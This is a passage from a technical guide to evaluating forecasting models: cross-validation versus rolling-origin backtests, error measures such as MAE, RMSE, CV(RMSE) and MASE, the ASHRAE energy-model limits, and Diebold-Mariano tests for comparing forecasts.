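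The paper's simulations used 1,000 series of 200 values from each of three stationary processes. In one, each value depended on the previous three, in another, each random shock also affected the next value, and the third had a twelve-month seasonal pattern. Cross-validation consistently estimated the error more accurately than a single split, provided that the model was correctly specified. In a working-paper version, Bergmeir and colleagues report that ordinary cross-validation also compared well with non-dependent cross-validation, which is unsurprising because the non-dependent method discards so many training rows.

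#### Checking the residuals

The usual check for correlated errors is the Ljung-Box test. It combines the residuals' autocorrelations r₁, r₂, … up to lag m into one number:

Q = n(n + 2) × [r₁²/(n − 1) + r₂²/(n − 2) + … + rₘ²/(n − m)].

If the errors are uncorrelated, Q roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom, or fewer if the tester allows for the number of fitted coefficients. A large Q means the model has missed some structure. R-bloggers' *cross validation for time series* (2016) announced an R function that runs k-fold cross-validation on autoregressive models and applies this test automatically. The function's help page, reproduced in Quantargo's *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model*, warns that if the test result is significant, the cross-validated errors may be too low and should not be used.

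Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Suppose 200 residuals have a correlation of 0.2 at lag one and none at other lags. A test of lag one alone gives Q = 8.1, well above the 5 percent threshold of 3.8. The function's default of 24 lags raises the threshold to 36.4, but the other 23 lags add only about 23 to Q by chance. The total is roughly 31, so the test would usually miss the correlation. Running the test with a few lags as well as with many is therefore worthwhile. The test also has the least power on short series, for which cross-validation is most tempting.

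Forecasts more than one step ahead usually fail the condition even when the model is right. If a model forecasts three steps ahead directly, each error contains the noise from three periods, and neighbouring errors share two of those periods. For a random walk, this gives neighbouring errors a correlation of two thirds. The tester needs to leave out at least h − 1 rows on each side of each test block to separate errors at horizon h.

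#### A remaining bias

The argument does not hold exactly even for one-step forecasts from the correct model. *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation* (Lusompa, 2025) shows this with the simplest autoregression, yₜ = ρyₜ₋₁ + εₜ. When the test row is the one for yₜ, the next row is normally in the training data and has yₜ as its input. Since yₜ includes εₜ, the estimate of ρ depends partly on the noise in the test row, so the third term in the squared error generally does not average to zero. The last row of the table is an exception because no later row uses its target as an input.

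Lusompa argues that Bergmeir and colleagues assumed this term was approximately zero and analysed how correlated errors affect a different part of the calculation. The bias can vary between candidates, so it could change which one is chosen. It disappears as the series grows, because each observation has less influence on the coefficients.

This is a valid correction to the theory, but Lusompa proves that the bias exists without estimating its size. *How big problem it is that cross-validation is biased?* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, argues more generally that such biases are often negligible, and that a slightly biased estimate can be better than an unbiased one if it varies much less. In the simulations with 200 values, cross-validation was more accurate than a single split despite any bias. Bias is a greater concern with a much shorter series, and Lusompa suggests blocked methods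 for anyone worried about it.

### What happens on real series

Most of the early evidence for cross-validation came from artificial, stationary series. In *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation*, Bergmeir and Benítez also included real series, but only stationary ones, and they too found that cross-validation gave better estimates than a single test on the last part of the data. Cerqueira and colleagues object that these comparisons were unfair because cross-validation averaged the errors from several folds, while the method that respected time order was tested only once, from one origin.

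*Evaluating time series forecasting models* compared 11 ways of estimating error, including repeated holdout, a rolling-origin backtest with a fixed-length window. Repeated holdout picks ten origins at random, trains on the 60 percent of the series before each one and tests on the next 10 percent. Each method estimated a model's error from the first 70 percent of a series, and the researchers compared this estimate with the model's actual error on the last 30 percent.

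On artificial series like those of Bergmeir and colleagues, the single holdout again did poorly. But on the series where each value depended on the previous three, the repeated holdout estimated error better than ordinary cross-validation did, and rolling-origin tests in blocks did better still. Blocked cross-validation was best on the series with carried-over shocks, and no method was clearly best on the seasonal series. Much of the apparent advantage of cross-validation had come from comparing it with a single holdout, which is a weak alternative.

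The results on real series changed between two versions of the study. In the 2019 preprint, with 31 stationary series and 31 others, the repeated holdout had the best average rank overall. The 2020 journal version used 174 series, of which 97 were stationary and 77 were not:

| | 2019 preprint | 2020 journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Best on stationary series | Shuffled cross-validation | Blocked cross-validation |
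| Best on non-stationary series | The two holdout methods | Repeated holdout |
| Shuffled cross-validation on stationary series | Best | Among the worst |
| Methods that tended to understate error | Cross-validation generally | Shuffled and modified cross-validation, and tests that moved one observation at a time |

The journal version deserves more weight because it has three times as many stationary series. The preprint's 31 stationary series were also less varied than that number suggests, since nine were share prices of aerospace companies over the same four years. In the journal version, blocked cross-validation performed well on both stationary and non-stationary series, ranking just behind repeated holdout on the non-stationary ones. The methods' ranking hardly changed as the series grew from a few hundred observations to 1,000, which weakens the claim that cross-validation is especially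 good for short series.

These ranks are averages, and the best method varied widely from one series to the next. They also compare the methods only on their error estimates. In the group's later study of model choice, shuffled cross-validation did almost as well as the best method.

#### Slow change

Real series differ in many ways at once, so we can't use them to tell how much change makes cross-validation unreliable. Schnaubelt (2019) controlled the change in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series* by generating autoregressive series whose mean, coefficients or variance shifted over time. He applied each testing method to the first 80 percent of a series and compared the estimated error with the actual error on the last 20 percent. In the main comparison, the series had 10,000 values and the coefficients varied by only about 10 percent.

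Cross-validation gave the most accurate estimates when the process generating the data stayed the same. As the changes in the process got stronger, its error grew faster than that of the methods that trained only on the past. It did particularly badly when the coefficients drifted in one direction or jumped, rather than moving in cycles. When a process drifts, a model tested on the middle of the series has trained on data from both before and after the test period, so its training data includes conditions much like those in the test. The deployed model can train only on data from before the period it forecasts.

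Schnaubelt found the same pattern when predicting which S&P 500 shares would do better than the median, using daily data from 1990 to 2015. Shuffled cross-validation gave the worst estimates, which differed from those of the time-ordered methods by around 10 percent of the estimated error. This difference could easily matter in a market where a good model is right only slightly more than half the time.

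### A trade-off between training data, coverage and time order

Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, puts all these methods into one framework. Li proves that no method can do all three things a tester would like: train every model on most of the data, cover most of the data with tests, and always train on data that comes before the test data.

The proof needs only counting. Suppose a series has 1,000 days, and the tester wants to test on 800 of them and train every model on at least 600. The earliest test day can't be later than day 201, or there would not be 800 days left. At most 200 days come before it, so the model tested on that day must take at least 400 of its 600 training days from later in the series. In general, let α be the smallest share of the series that any model trains on, β the share that the tests cover, and Λ the largest share that any model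 takes from after the start of its test data. Then

α + β ≤ 1 + Λ.

A method that never trains on the future has Λ = 0, so α and β can't add up to more than 1. Five-fold cross-validation has α = 0.8 and β = 1, which makes Λ at least 0.8.

This makes rolling-origin tests look worse than they are, because α describes only the smallest training set. A test on the last 500 of 1,000 days, in ten blocks of 50 with an expanding window, has α = 0.5, but its models train on 725 days on average and the last one trains on 950. Li gives a separate formula for the average, which is more useful for judging how much a backtest loses through short training periods.

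Li also argues that the harm from future training data depends on how close it is to the test data, not on how much there is. An experiment illustrates this with 3,000 independent random daily returns. The target was the total return over the next 20 days, and the inputs were four moving averages of past returns. For each forecast, the model found the training row with the most similar inputs and copied its target. The returns were unpredictable, so the true correlation between forecasts and outcomes was zero.

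| Test | Reported correlation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled 5-fold | 0.318 | 0.012 |
| Blocked 5-fold | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Purged 5-fold | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| Rolling origin with a 20-day gap | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| Single split with a 20-day gap | 0.044 | 0.028 |

Shuffled cross-validation made worthless forecasts look skilful because the training row most similar to a test row was often from the day before or after and had almost the same target. Blocked cross-validation used just as much future data but showed almost no skill. The single split had the largest standard error because it tested on the fewest days.

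The general claim about distance goes a little too far, because the number of test rows with future training rows close by also matters. Li's theorem sets an upper limit on the harm that depends on the distance to the nearest future training row, but this does not show that the amount of future training data is irrelevant. Blocked cross-validation also has future training rows one day away at the edges of its test blocks. It did well because few test rows were near an edge, and Li allows for this by averaging the limit over all the test rows.

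The experiment is also close to a worst case, because a model that copies its nearest neighbour benefits fully from overlapping targets, while a linear regression with four coefficients could hardly benefit. Shuffling is therefore dangerous for choosing between models as well as for estimating error, because it favours the candidate that benefits most from the overlap.

Li concludes that nobody should use shuffled cross-validation on data with any serial dependence. But elsewhere in the same paper, Li accepts the result of Bergmeir and colleagues for autoregressions with uncorrelated errors. Those series are serially dependent, since each value depends on earlier ones, so the two positions contradict each other. The noise experiment does not refute the result, because its neighbouring targets have a correlation of 0.95, which violates the condition of uncorrelated errors. A Ljung-Box test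 would detect this violation.

The ban is still reasonable practical advice. Blocked cross-validation needs the same number of fits as the shuffled version and trains on the same amount of data, so a forecaster gains very little by shuffling.

### Choosing between cross-validation and a rolling origin

The type of model is the easiest thing to check. Exponential smoothing carries its estimate forward from each observation to the next, so it can't be trained in the ordinary way on rows with gaps between them. The result for autoregressions doesn't cover models that take the date or other series as inputs. If any candidate is one of these types, all the candidates should be evaluated with a rolling-origin backtest so that their scores are comparable.

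A rolling origin is also needed when a series' behaviour has changed or seems likely to change. A steady trend is less of a problem, because the forecaster can often remove it by modelling the change from one period to the next. But neither this step nor a gap around the test blocks will fix a drifting relationship between past and future values.

If a series is stable and the models use only lagged values, the choice between cross-validation and a rolling-origin test depends on the length of the series. The rolling-origin test is still preferable if the series is long enough for a few dozen origins over at least one full seasonal cycle, because it reproduces the refitting schedule and reporting delays, which cross-validation ignores. Blocked cross-validation is then useful for tuning a model's settings within the training data at each refit, especially when tuning with rolling-origin tests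 would take too long.

Cross-validation is most useful when the series is too short for a rolling-origin test to give many forecasts. Take a monthly series with 60 values and models that use twelve lags. A rolling-origin test with its first origin at month 36 gives 24 one-step forecasts, while blocked cross-validation tests all 48 rows. With five blocks, each model trains on about 38 rows. A full gap of twelve rows on each side would leave only 14 to 18 for the three middle blocks, barely enough to estimate twelve coefficients and an intercept. Here a forecaster should use blocks with no gap for one-step forecasts, or a gap of h − 1 rows for forecasts h steps ahead. Targets that cover several periods need purging, which removes training rows whose targets overlap those in the test block. If the one-step residuals are still correlated, the model needs more lags or a different form, and its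 cross-validated score should be ignored until the correlation is gone.

The naive forecast can be scored on the same rows, since it just repeats the latest input. After cross-validation has selected a model, it is still worth running that model from the few late origins the series allows. A dozen forecasts in time order are too few to choose a model, but they may reveal an error far larger than the cross-validation estimate.

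## Choosing the error measure: MAE, RMSE, CV(RMSE) and scaled errors

Backtests and cross-validation both produce a set of errors for each candidate model. An error measure condenses each set into one number, and the choice of measure can change which candidate ranks first. The measures differ mainly in how heavily they weight large errors and in what, if anything, they divide the errors by.

### Definitions

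The error e = y − ŷ is the actual value minus the forecast, so it is positive when the forecast is too low. The table gives the common measures for n errors, where ȳ is the mean of the actual values. The last two columns show the results for the twelve-value example, in which the rolling-origin backtest produced 18 errors for each candidate.

| Measure | Formula | Naive forecast | Four-value average |
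|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error (MAE) | Σ∣e∣ / n | 3.78 | 4.61 |
| Root mean squared error (RMSE) | √(Σe² / n) | 4.38 | 5.11 |
| Mean error, or bias | Σe / n | 0.00 | 2.50 |
| CV(RMSE) | 100 × RMSE / ȳ | 4.0% | 4.7% |
| Normalised mean bias error (NMBE) | 100 × mean error / ȳ | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) | 100 × Σ(∣e∣ / ∣y∣) / n | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| Mean absolute scaled error (MASE) | MAE / q | 1.62 | 1.98 |

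The CV in CV(RMSE) stands for coefficient of variation. In MASE, q is the mean absolute error of one-step naive forecasts within the training data, or of seasonal naive forecasts if the data are seasonal. Here the first four values change by 2, 1 and 4, so q is 2.33.

The naive forecast scores best on every measure, but its mean error is zero only because it was too low while the series rose and, by coincidence, too high by the same total after the peak. Since large errors can cancel like this, the mean error is better for diagnosing a candidate than for choosing one. The four-value average has a mean error of 2.5 because it lagged behind the rising series.

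MASE can also mislead. The naive forecast scores 1.62 here, even though a value below 1 is supposed to mean that a candidate beats it. This is partly because q comes from one-step forecasts, while the test includes forecasts two and three steps ahead. Dividing each candidate's MAE by the naive forecast's MAE on the same dates and horizons avoids the problem. The four-value average then scores 4.61/3.78 = 1.22, so its MAE is 22 percent higher than the naive forecast's.

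### The mean, the median and the cost of an error

Squared error favours forecasts of the mean, and absolute error favours forecasts of the median. If the possible outcomes have mean μ and variance σ², a forecast of f has an expected squared error of σ² + (μ − f)², which is smallest when f = μ. Raising f slightly increases the absolute error for every outcome below f and reduces it by the same amount for every outcome above f. The expected absolute error therefore falls as long as more than half of the probability lies above f, and stops falling at the median.

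The difference is large when the outcomes are lopsided. Suppose a bakery sells none of a certain cake on six days out of ten and five on each of the other four, so the median is 0 and the mean is 2. Forecasting 0 every day gives an MAE of 2.0 and an RMSE of 3.16, while forecasting 2 gives an MAE of 2.4 and an RMSE of 2.45. A baker who chose between these forecasts by MAE would pick 0 and never bake the cake, even though it sells on four days out of ten.

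RMSE does not solve the baker's problem either, because missed sales and leftover cakes have different costs. If each missed sale loses 4 euros and each leftover cake wastes 1 euro, the average daily cost is 8 euros for baking none, 6 for baking two and 3 for baking five. At these costs, an extra cake is worth baking if the chance of selling it is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent, so the baker needs a forecast of the 80th percentile of demand. Someone who knows the costs this well should score the candidates in euros. MAE is a good substitute when every unit of error costs about the same in both directions, and RMSE is when large errors cost disproportionately more than small ones.

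The same reasoning applies to fitting. A model trained to minimise squared error estimates the mean, so it is at a disadvantage when scored by MAE. Hewamalage and colleagues criticise papers that score by MAE but train only the proposed method on absolute error and its competitors on squared error. This mismatch may also have hurt the Los Angeles regression, which beat the naive forecast on R² but lost narrowly on average absolute error. Least squares is the usual way to fit such a regression, and smoke skews the distribution of air quality. A fair test either trains every candidate on the scoring measure, where the software allows it, or enters the squared-error and absolute-error versions of a model as separate candidates.

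### When MAE and RMSE disagree

Suppose candidate A misses by 5 on each of four forecasts, while candidate B misses by 1, 1, 1 and 13. The MAE is 5 for A and 4 for B, so B wins. The RMSE is 5 for A and √(172/4) = 6.56 for B, so A wins. The two measures are linked by a simple identity:

RMSE² = MAE² + variance of the absolute errors.

For B, this is 43 = 16 + 27. RMSE equals MAE only when all the errors are the same size, as A's are, and rises further above MAE as their sizes vary more.

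The right choice again depends on how the forecast is used. If the errors are shortfalls and the planner keeps 6 units in reserve, A never causes a shortage and B causes one of 7 units. If the planner has no reserve and buys each missing unit at a fixed price, B is cheaper because the planner buys 16 units instead of 20.

RMSE also makes the result depend on very few forecasts. B's error of 13 contributes 169 of its total squared error of 172, so without that one date B would win easily on both measures. In a longer test with 99 errors of 1 and a single error of 100, the MAE is 1.99 and the RMSE is 10.05. If the large error comes from a broken meter, the tester should correct the reading or drop the date for every candidate. If it comes from a real event, that forecast may be the most important in the test, and deleting it to improve the average would be a mistake. The tester can report the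 largest error in one extra column beside the MAE.

### Dividing by the mean

CV(RMSE) is the RMSE as a percentage of the series' average value. If the actual values in the last example average 100, CV(RMSE) is 5 percent for A and 6.56 percent for B. If they average 20, it is 25 percent and 32.8 percent, even though the errors are the same.

When all candidates forecast the same dates of the same series, the tester divides every RMSE by the same mean, so CV(RMSE) ranks them in the same order as RMSE. The division matters only for comparing different series or comparing a result with a fixed limit.

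CV(RMSE) divides the RMSE by the mean, so the mean has to be a sensible measure of the series' scale. In a house with solar panels that imports electricity at night and exports it by day, the two can nearly cancel. If net demand averages 0.05 kilowatts and the RMSE is 0.5 kilowatts, CV(RMSE) is 1,000 percent, however useful the forecasts are. A trend causes a less obvious problem. If a shop's sales average 100 in one test year and 200 in the next, and the RMSE is 10 in both, CV(RMSE) falls from 10 to 5 percent even though the errors are just as large. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that dividing by the mean does not put strongly trending series on a common scale, though new evaluation measures are sometimes based on the assumption that it does.

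CV(RMSE) also needs a variable with a natural zero. With a mean of 20°C, an RMSE of 1°C gives a CV(RMSE) of 5 percent, but the same error gives 2.6 percent in Fahrenheit and 0.3 percent in kelvin. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) nevertheless set a target of 5 percent for predictions of water temperature in a cooling system. Plain RMSE in degrees would be easier to interpret.

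### The ASHRAE limits

CV(RMSE) is used mostly in studies of energy use in buildings. When a contractor replaces a building's boiler and is paid out of the savings, both sides need to know how much energy the building would have used with the old one, which nobody can measure. ASHRAE, a society of heating and air-conditioning engineers, published Guideline 14 in 2002 to standardise the calculation. Haberl, Culp and Claridge (2005), who sat on its committee, describe the method in *ASHRAE's Guideline 14-2002 for Measurement of Energy and Demand Savings*. The analyst fits a baseline model to energy use before the work, uses it to predict energy use under the conditions after the work, such as the weather, and subtracts the metered use from the prediction. The current edition, from 2023, also covers water savings.

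The guideline uses a version of CV(RMSE) with a correction for fitting:

CV(RMSE) = 100 × √(Σe² / (n − p)) / ȳ,

where p is the number of parameters that the analyst adjusted to match the data. Dividing by n − p instead of n partly makes up for the fact that a fitted model's residuals are smaller than its errors on new data. For a model with five coefficients fitted to twelve monthly bills, it raises the result by 31 percent. For a simulation checked against 8,760 hourly readings, where the guideline sets p at 1, the correction makes no visible difference. In a backtest, the test data played no part in the fitting, so the tester should divide by n.

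The limits depend on the type of model and the frequency of the data. For a simulation calibrated to a building, the 2014 edition allows a CV(RMSE) of up to 30 percent with hourly data and 15 percent with monthly data. The corresponding limits on NMBE are ±10 and ±5 percent. The monthly limits are tighter because hourly errors partly cancel in a monthly total. For regression models of a whole building, Haberl and colleagues give limits of 25 percent for energy use and 35 percent for demand, given at least 12 months of data before and after the work. A project that can't meet these requirements may instead calculate the uncertainty of its savings, which must be less than half of the savings at 68 percent confidence. EVO, which publishes a widely used international protocol for measuring savings, refers questions about calibration limits to ASHRAE and US federal guidelines.

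These limits apply to the data the analyst used to fit or calibrate the model. So does the guidance from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL, 2019), which suggests a CV(RMSE) below 25 percent and an R² above 0.7 for the baseline period. A model can meet both thresholds and still forecast badly.

Some researchers apply the limits to forecasts anyway. *A physics-based domain adaptation framework for modelling and forecasting building energy systems* (2022) used the hourly limits to judge predictions for inputs outside the training data. This is a stricter test than the guideline's own, since errors are usually larger on new data. But a forecast that meets the limits may be no better than a very simple one.

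### Ten energy models tested on a later year

*Accuracy of automated measurement and verification (M&V) techniques for energy savings* (Granderson, Touzani and colleagues, 2016) provides evidence of this. The study, from the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory, used commercial buildings where the researchers knew of no major efficiency work, so the metered use was a fair measure of what a baseline model should have predicted. Each of ten models trained on 15-minute electricity readings and outdoor temperatures, then predicted the following 12 months without seeing the meter data for that period. Of the 537 buildings, 441 had enough data for a full year of training.

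The next table gives results for five of the models after a year of training. The mean-week model is a simple benchmark. For every Tuesday at 3 p.m., for example, it predicts the average of all past Tuesdays at that hour. The percentiles are across buildings.

| Model | CV(RMSE), 15-minute: median | CV(RMSE), 15-minute: 75th percentile | CV(RMSE), daily: median | NMBE: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
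| Regression with a drift term | 17.8% | 28.8% | 11.7% | 0.35% |
| Nearest neighbours and a linear model | 19.3% | 26.8% | 11.8% | −2.97% |
| Time of week and temperature | 20.2% | 31.1% | 12.7% | −1.25% |
| Binning and regression | 20.8% | 55.4% | 11.9% | −1.10% |
| Mean week | 22.8% | 35.9% | 16.9% | −1.93% |

The mean-week model ignores temperature, yet its CV(RMSE) was below 25 percent for more than half of the buildings. An analyst who accepted any model under that limit would often accept one that the drift regression could improve on considerably. With only three months of training data, the mean-week model had a lower median error than six of the other nine models. Comparing a model with a simple benchmark on the same building is therefore more informative than applying a fixed limit.

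The best model depends on whether the reader compares medians or 75th percentiles. The drift regression had the lowest median CV(RMSE), but the nearest-neighbour model had the lowest 75th percentile, which suggests that it was safer on difficult buildings. However, the nearest-neighbour model produced no predictions for 24 of the 441 buildings, while the drift regression missed seven and the mean week missed none. If those 24 were difficult, leaving them out improved its score. The binning model's CV(RMSE) was ordinary at the median but very poor at the 75th percentile, so an average or a median alone would not fully describe its performance.

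CV(RMSE) also depends on the time interval. Across the ten models, the median averaged 19.7 percent for 15-minute readings and 12.9 percent for daily totals of the same predictions. If the errors within a day had been independent, adding up 96 of them would have reduced it to about 2 percent, so most of the error must have come from predictions that were too high or too low for whole days. This matters because ASHRAE's formula for the uncertainty of savings takes CV(RMSE) as an input. *Validation of methods to estimate the uncertainty of buildings energy savings* (2026) found the formula satisfactory on average in simulations, but its accuracy fell quickly as autocorrelation increased.

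NMBE does not depend on the interval, and it is the more important of the two measures for a claim about annual savings. With the time-of-week model, a quarter of the buildings had an NMBE of −5.85 percent or lower, which means the model overestimated their annual use by at least 5.85 percent. If such a building really saved 10 percent, its calculated savings would be about 16 percent. The researchers note that the general tendency to overestimate may reflect falling energy use in the buildings rather than a fault in the models. Comparing studies requires checking the sign convention, because some studies define the error as forecast minus actual, which makes an overestimate positive.

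*Development and application of a machine learning supported methodology* (2018) chose between energy models by their CV(RMSE) on test data, and used NMBE only as supporting evidence because positive and negative errors can cancel. This is reasonable with only one test period, since a small NMBE could easily be due to chance. With several test years, a bias that keeps the same sign would be a good reason to reject a model even if its CV(RMSE) is low.

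The models received the actual temperatures of the test year, so their predictions were not quite forecasts. This is correct for measuring savings, because the analyst knows the weather by then. A manager budgeting for next year's electricity doesn't know the weather yet and should expect larger errors.

*Automated Measurement and Verification* (Granderson, Price and colleagues, 2015), an earlier study from the same laboratory, tested whether models that fit the training year well also predict the next year accurately. It applied five published models to 389 buildings in Northern California, then kept only the buildings where each model's monthly MAPE was below 3 percent in the training year. For a regression on day, time and temperature, 112 buildings qualified. This restriction excluded many of that model's worst failures, reducing the 90th-percentile error in the annual total from 19.4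 to 10.2 percent, but it did not improve accuracy in a typical building, as the median error rose slightly from 4.5 to 4.7 percent.

### Percentage and scaled errors

MAPE is popular because percentages are easy to understand, but it divides each error by the actual value on that date. A single zero makes it undefined, and a value near zero can produce an error that outweighs all the others in the test. Hewamalage and colleagues report seeing it used on series with values between −1 and 1, where it is clearly unsuitable.

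Even when all the values are well above zero, MAPE favours forecasts that are too low. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 50 or 150. A forecast of 100 is wrong by 100 percent if demand is 50 and by 33 percent if it is 150, for a MAPE of 67 percent. A forecast of 50 is wrong by 0 and 67 percent, for a MAPE of 33 percent. The lower forecast has half the MAPE, although both have an MAE of 50.

MASE doesn't divide by individual values, so it can handle zeros in the test data. It fails when the training data never change, because q is then zero. This would happen with a spare part that nobody ordered during the training period. MASE is also unstable when the training data hardly change. A product that sold in small, steady numbers during training and then became popular will have a very large MASE under any forecasting method.

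In a rolling-origin backtest, the tester also has to decide whether to recalculate q at each origin. If q stays fixed, the models rank the same on a single series as they do under MAE. Recalculating q gives less weight to origins that follow a volatile stretch, which can change which model ranks first.

For intermittent demand, where most values are zero, MAE and MASE have the bakery problem, because a forecast of zero often scores best. RMSE is better because it favours a forecast of the average demand, and a measure based on the cost of stock and lost sales is better than RMSE.

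### Combining series and horizons

When a backtest covers many series, adding up the raw errors can let the largest series determine which candidate wins. Suppose one product sells 1,000 units a week and another sells 10. Candidate A has MAEs of 100 and 2 on the two products, and candidate B has 110 and 1. A has the lower total, 102 against 111. As percentages of average sales, A's errors are 10 and 20 percent and B's are 11 and 10 percent, so B has the lower average, 10.5 against 15 percent. If a missed unit costs the same for both products, the total is the right measure. If it doesn't, the tester can weight each product's errors by its profit per unit.

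The arithmetic mean of error ratios can make either model look worse, depending on which model's error is the denominator. If model A's error is half of model B's on one series and twice B's on another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their mean is 1.25, so A appears to be 25 percent worse. Dividing B's errors by A's gives the same two ratios in the opposite order, so B also appears to be 25 percent worse. The geometric mean, √(0.5 × 2) = 1, correctly shows a tie. However, it doesn't work when an error is exactly zero, and a very small error can dominate it.

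The tester should also combine the forecasts the way the user will. In the 2015 study, the average error in a single building's annual use was 10.7 percent for one group of 14 buildings, but the group's total was wrong by only 1.9 percent because high and low predictions cancelled. This helps a utility that reports savings for the whole group, but not the owner of one building. Errors don't always cancel so fully. In another group, with 53 buildings, the average error was 15.1 percent and the total was still 9.6 percent too high.

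Comparing models on totals over a long period can hide differences between them. In that study, the five models' median errors ranged only from 4.5 to 4.8 percent for the annual total, but from 8.1 to 13.8 percent for individual months.

Pooling horizons raises a similar issue, because errors usually grow with distance from the origin. On a random walk, the naive forecast's expected squared error is proportional to the horizon, so in a test that pools horizons 1 to 10, the last five contribute 40/55, or 73 percent, of its expected total squared error. A candidate's accuracy one step ahead therefore has little effect on its score. A user who wants to give the horizons equal weight can divide the errors at each horizon by the naive forecast's error at that horizon.

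Averaging the RMSE over two origins differs from calculating it once from all the errors. If the RMSE is 3 at one origin and 9 at another with the same number of forecasts, the average is 6, but the RMSE of all the errors is √45 ≈ 6.71. Either method is acceptable if the tester uses the same one for every candidate and reports which it is.

### Plots of one-step forecasts

Plots over time make one-step forecasts look more accurate than they are, but they can also make a good forecast look bad. The naive forecast from a single origin is a flat line, and users may reject it as unrealistic even when the series is a random walk, for which no other forecast is better.

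Hewamalage and colleagues suggest plotting actual values against forecasts. This removes the time axis, along which a forecast that lags the series can look accurate because the horizontal gap is small. But if a series wanders between 100 and 500 and moves by about 5 a day, any forecast that stays near the last value will produce points close to the diagonal. A plot of the actual change since the forecast origin against the forecast change is more revealing. The naive forecast appears as a vertical line at zero, and a model that can predict the changes produces a sloping cloud of points.

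### Forecasts of a range or a probability

Some users need the whole range of likely outcomes, so the tester has to score the stated probabilities as well as a central value. A basic check is coverage: about 90 percent of the actual values should fall inside the 90 percent intervals. Intervals that are too wide on some dates and too narrow on others can still pass this check, so the tester also needs a score that takes precision into account. For a forecast f of quantile τ, such as 0.8 for the 80th percentile, the pinball loss is τ(y − f) when the actual value y is above the forecast and (1 − τ)(f − y) when it is below. The expected loss is lowest when f is the true quantile. At τ = 0.8, each unit short adds four times as much loss as each unit over, which matches the bakery's costs. Averaging the loss over many evenly spaced quantiles approximates half of the continuous ranked probability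 score, a standard measure for complete distributions. That score equals the absolute error when a forecast puts all its probability on one value, so the tester can compare probabilistic and single-value forecasts on the same scale.

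## Deciding whether one candidate is better than another

One candidate will almost always have a lower error than the other, whichever error measure the tester uses. Its lead may come from better forecasting or from a lucky set of dates. A significance test estimates how large a lead could arise by luck alone, but it does not settle which candidate to use.

### Differences in loss

The loss is the penalty for a single forecast, usually its absolute or squared error. At each origin, the tester subtracts one candidate's loss from the other's:

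dₜ = L(e₁,ₜ) − L(e₂,ₜ).

A positive difference means that candidate 1 did worse. The mean of the differences, d̄, equals the gap between the two average scores, but the individual differences show how consistently one candidate beat the other.

Subtracting one candidate's errors from another's on the same days removes much of the noise, because candidates tend to miss the same surprises. Suppose one model's absolute errors on three days are 5, 30 and 8, and another's are 4, 28 and 7. The differences are 1, 2 and 1, so the second model was better every day. The averages alone, 14.3 and 13, seem impossible to tell apart because each model's errors vary so much from day to day.

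In the twelve-value example, subtracting the naive forecast's one-step absolute errors from those of the four-value average gives differences of 3, 1.25, 1.25, 3, 1.25 and −1.25, with a mean of 1.42.

### Why overlapping forecasts count for less

Forecasts made several steps ahead from neighbouring origins span overlapping periods, so a single unexpected event can affect the errors of several forecasts. A candidate that happened to predict better around that one event can then appear to have won several times.

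If the series is a random walk, the naive forecast's h-step errors from origins j steps apart have a correlation of 1 − j/h, and if the noise is normal, their squares have a correlation of (1 − j/h)². Summed over all the overlapping origins, these correlations make the variance of the average squared error 2.1 times what it would be for independent errors at h = 3, and 8 times at h = 12. A backtest with 120 monthly forecasts, each a year ahead, therefore measures the average squared error about as precisely as 15 independent forecasts would.

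Keeping all the forecasts is still better than spacing the origins h steps apart, but the tester has to allow for the correlation when calculating the uncertainty.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

The standard way to do this is a test that Diebold and Mariano published in 1995. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, describe it along with several later versions. For P differences, the statistic is

DM = √P × d̄ / σ̂, where σ̂² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₕ₋₁).

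γ₀ is the variance of the differences, and γⱼ is the covariance between differences j origins apart. For one-step-ahead forecasts, only the γ₀ term remains. If the two candidates are equally accurate in the long run and the differences are stationary, DM roughly follows a standard normal distribution in a long test, so it falls outside ±1.96 about 5 percent of the time. DM is also the t-statistic of the intercept in a regression of the differences on a constant (*Electricity Market Predictability*, 2025). That study averaged the daily differences within each month before testing, which left a series with little autocorrelation.

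The normal distribution makes short tests look too conclusive. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed a correction in 1997, which multiplies DM by

√[(P + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/P) / P]

and compares the result with a t distribution with P − 1 degrees of freedom. The correction is still in common use. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), which compares machine-learning forecasts with those of a traditional inflation model, applies it to tests of just over 200 forecasts, although at that length it changes a one-step result by less than 0.3 percent.

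The correction matters much more with six forecasts. The differences in the twelve-value example have a variance of 2.03, so σ̂ is 1.43 and DM is √6 × 1.42/1.43 = 2.43. That is above the uncorrected threshold of 1.96, which would make the naive forecast significantly better. The correction multiplies 2.43 by √(5/6) to give 2.22, and the threshold for five degrees of freedom is 2.57, so the lead is not significant. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in mean absolute error runs from −0.22 to 3.06. This interval is more informative than the test result because it shows that the naive forecast could be far more accurate than the average but is unlikely to be much less accurate.

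Three steps ahead, the mean difference is 0.08. The covariances are γ₀ = 6.53, γ₁ = 3.64 and γ₂ = −0.93, which makes σ̂² 11.97. This is nearly twice the plain variance, so the six differences carry about as much information about the mean as three independent ones. In a real test, six differences would be far too few to estimate the covariances, and the formula can produce a negative variance with unlucky data.

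#### Long horizons and rare misses

The correction isn't enough for long horizons. Shin and Schor simulated pairs of equally accurate forecasts, so a test at the 5 percent level should wrongly find a difference 5 percent of the time. With 75 forecasts made twelve steps ahead, the original test found one 16 percent of the time and the corrected test 10.8 percent. They prefer "fixed-smoothing" versions, which include covariances between more distant origins and raise the threshold to allow for the noise in estimating them. One of these found a difference 5.2 percent of the time.

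The choice of test version can change the conclusion. Shin and Schor compare a survey of professional forecasters with a no-change forecast for US output growth over 40 quarters. The original statistic is 2.79 and the corrected one is 2.76, both clearly significant. The fixed-smoothing version gives 2.26, which is below its threshold of about 2.64 and therefore not significant. When the versions disagree, Shin and Schor recommend trusting the fixed-smoothing result.

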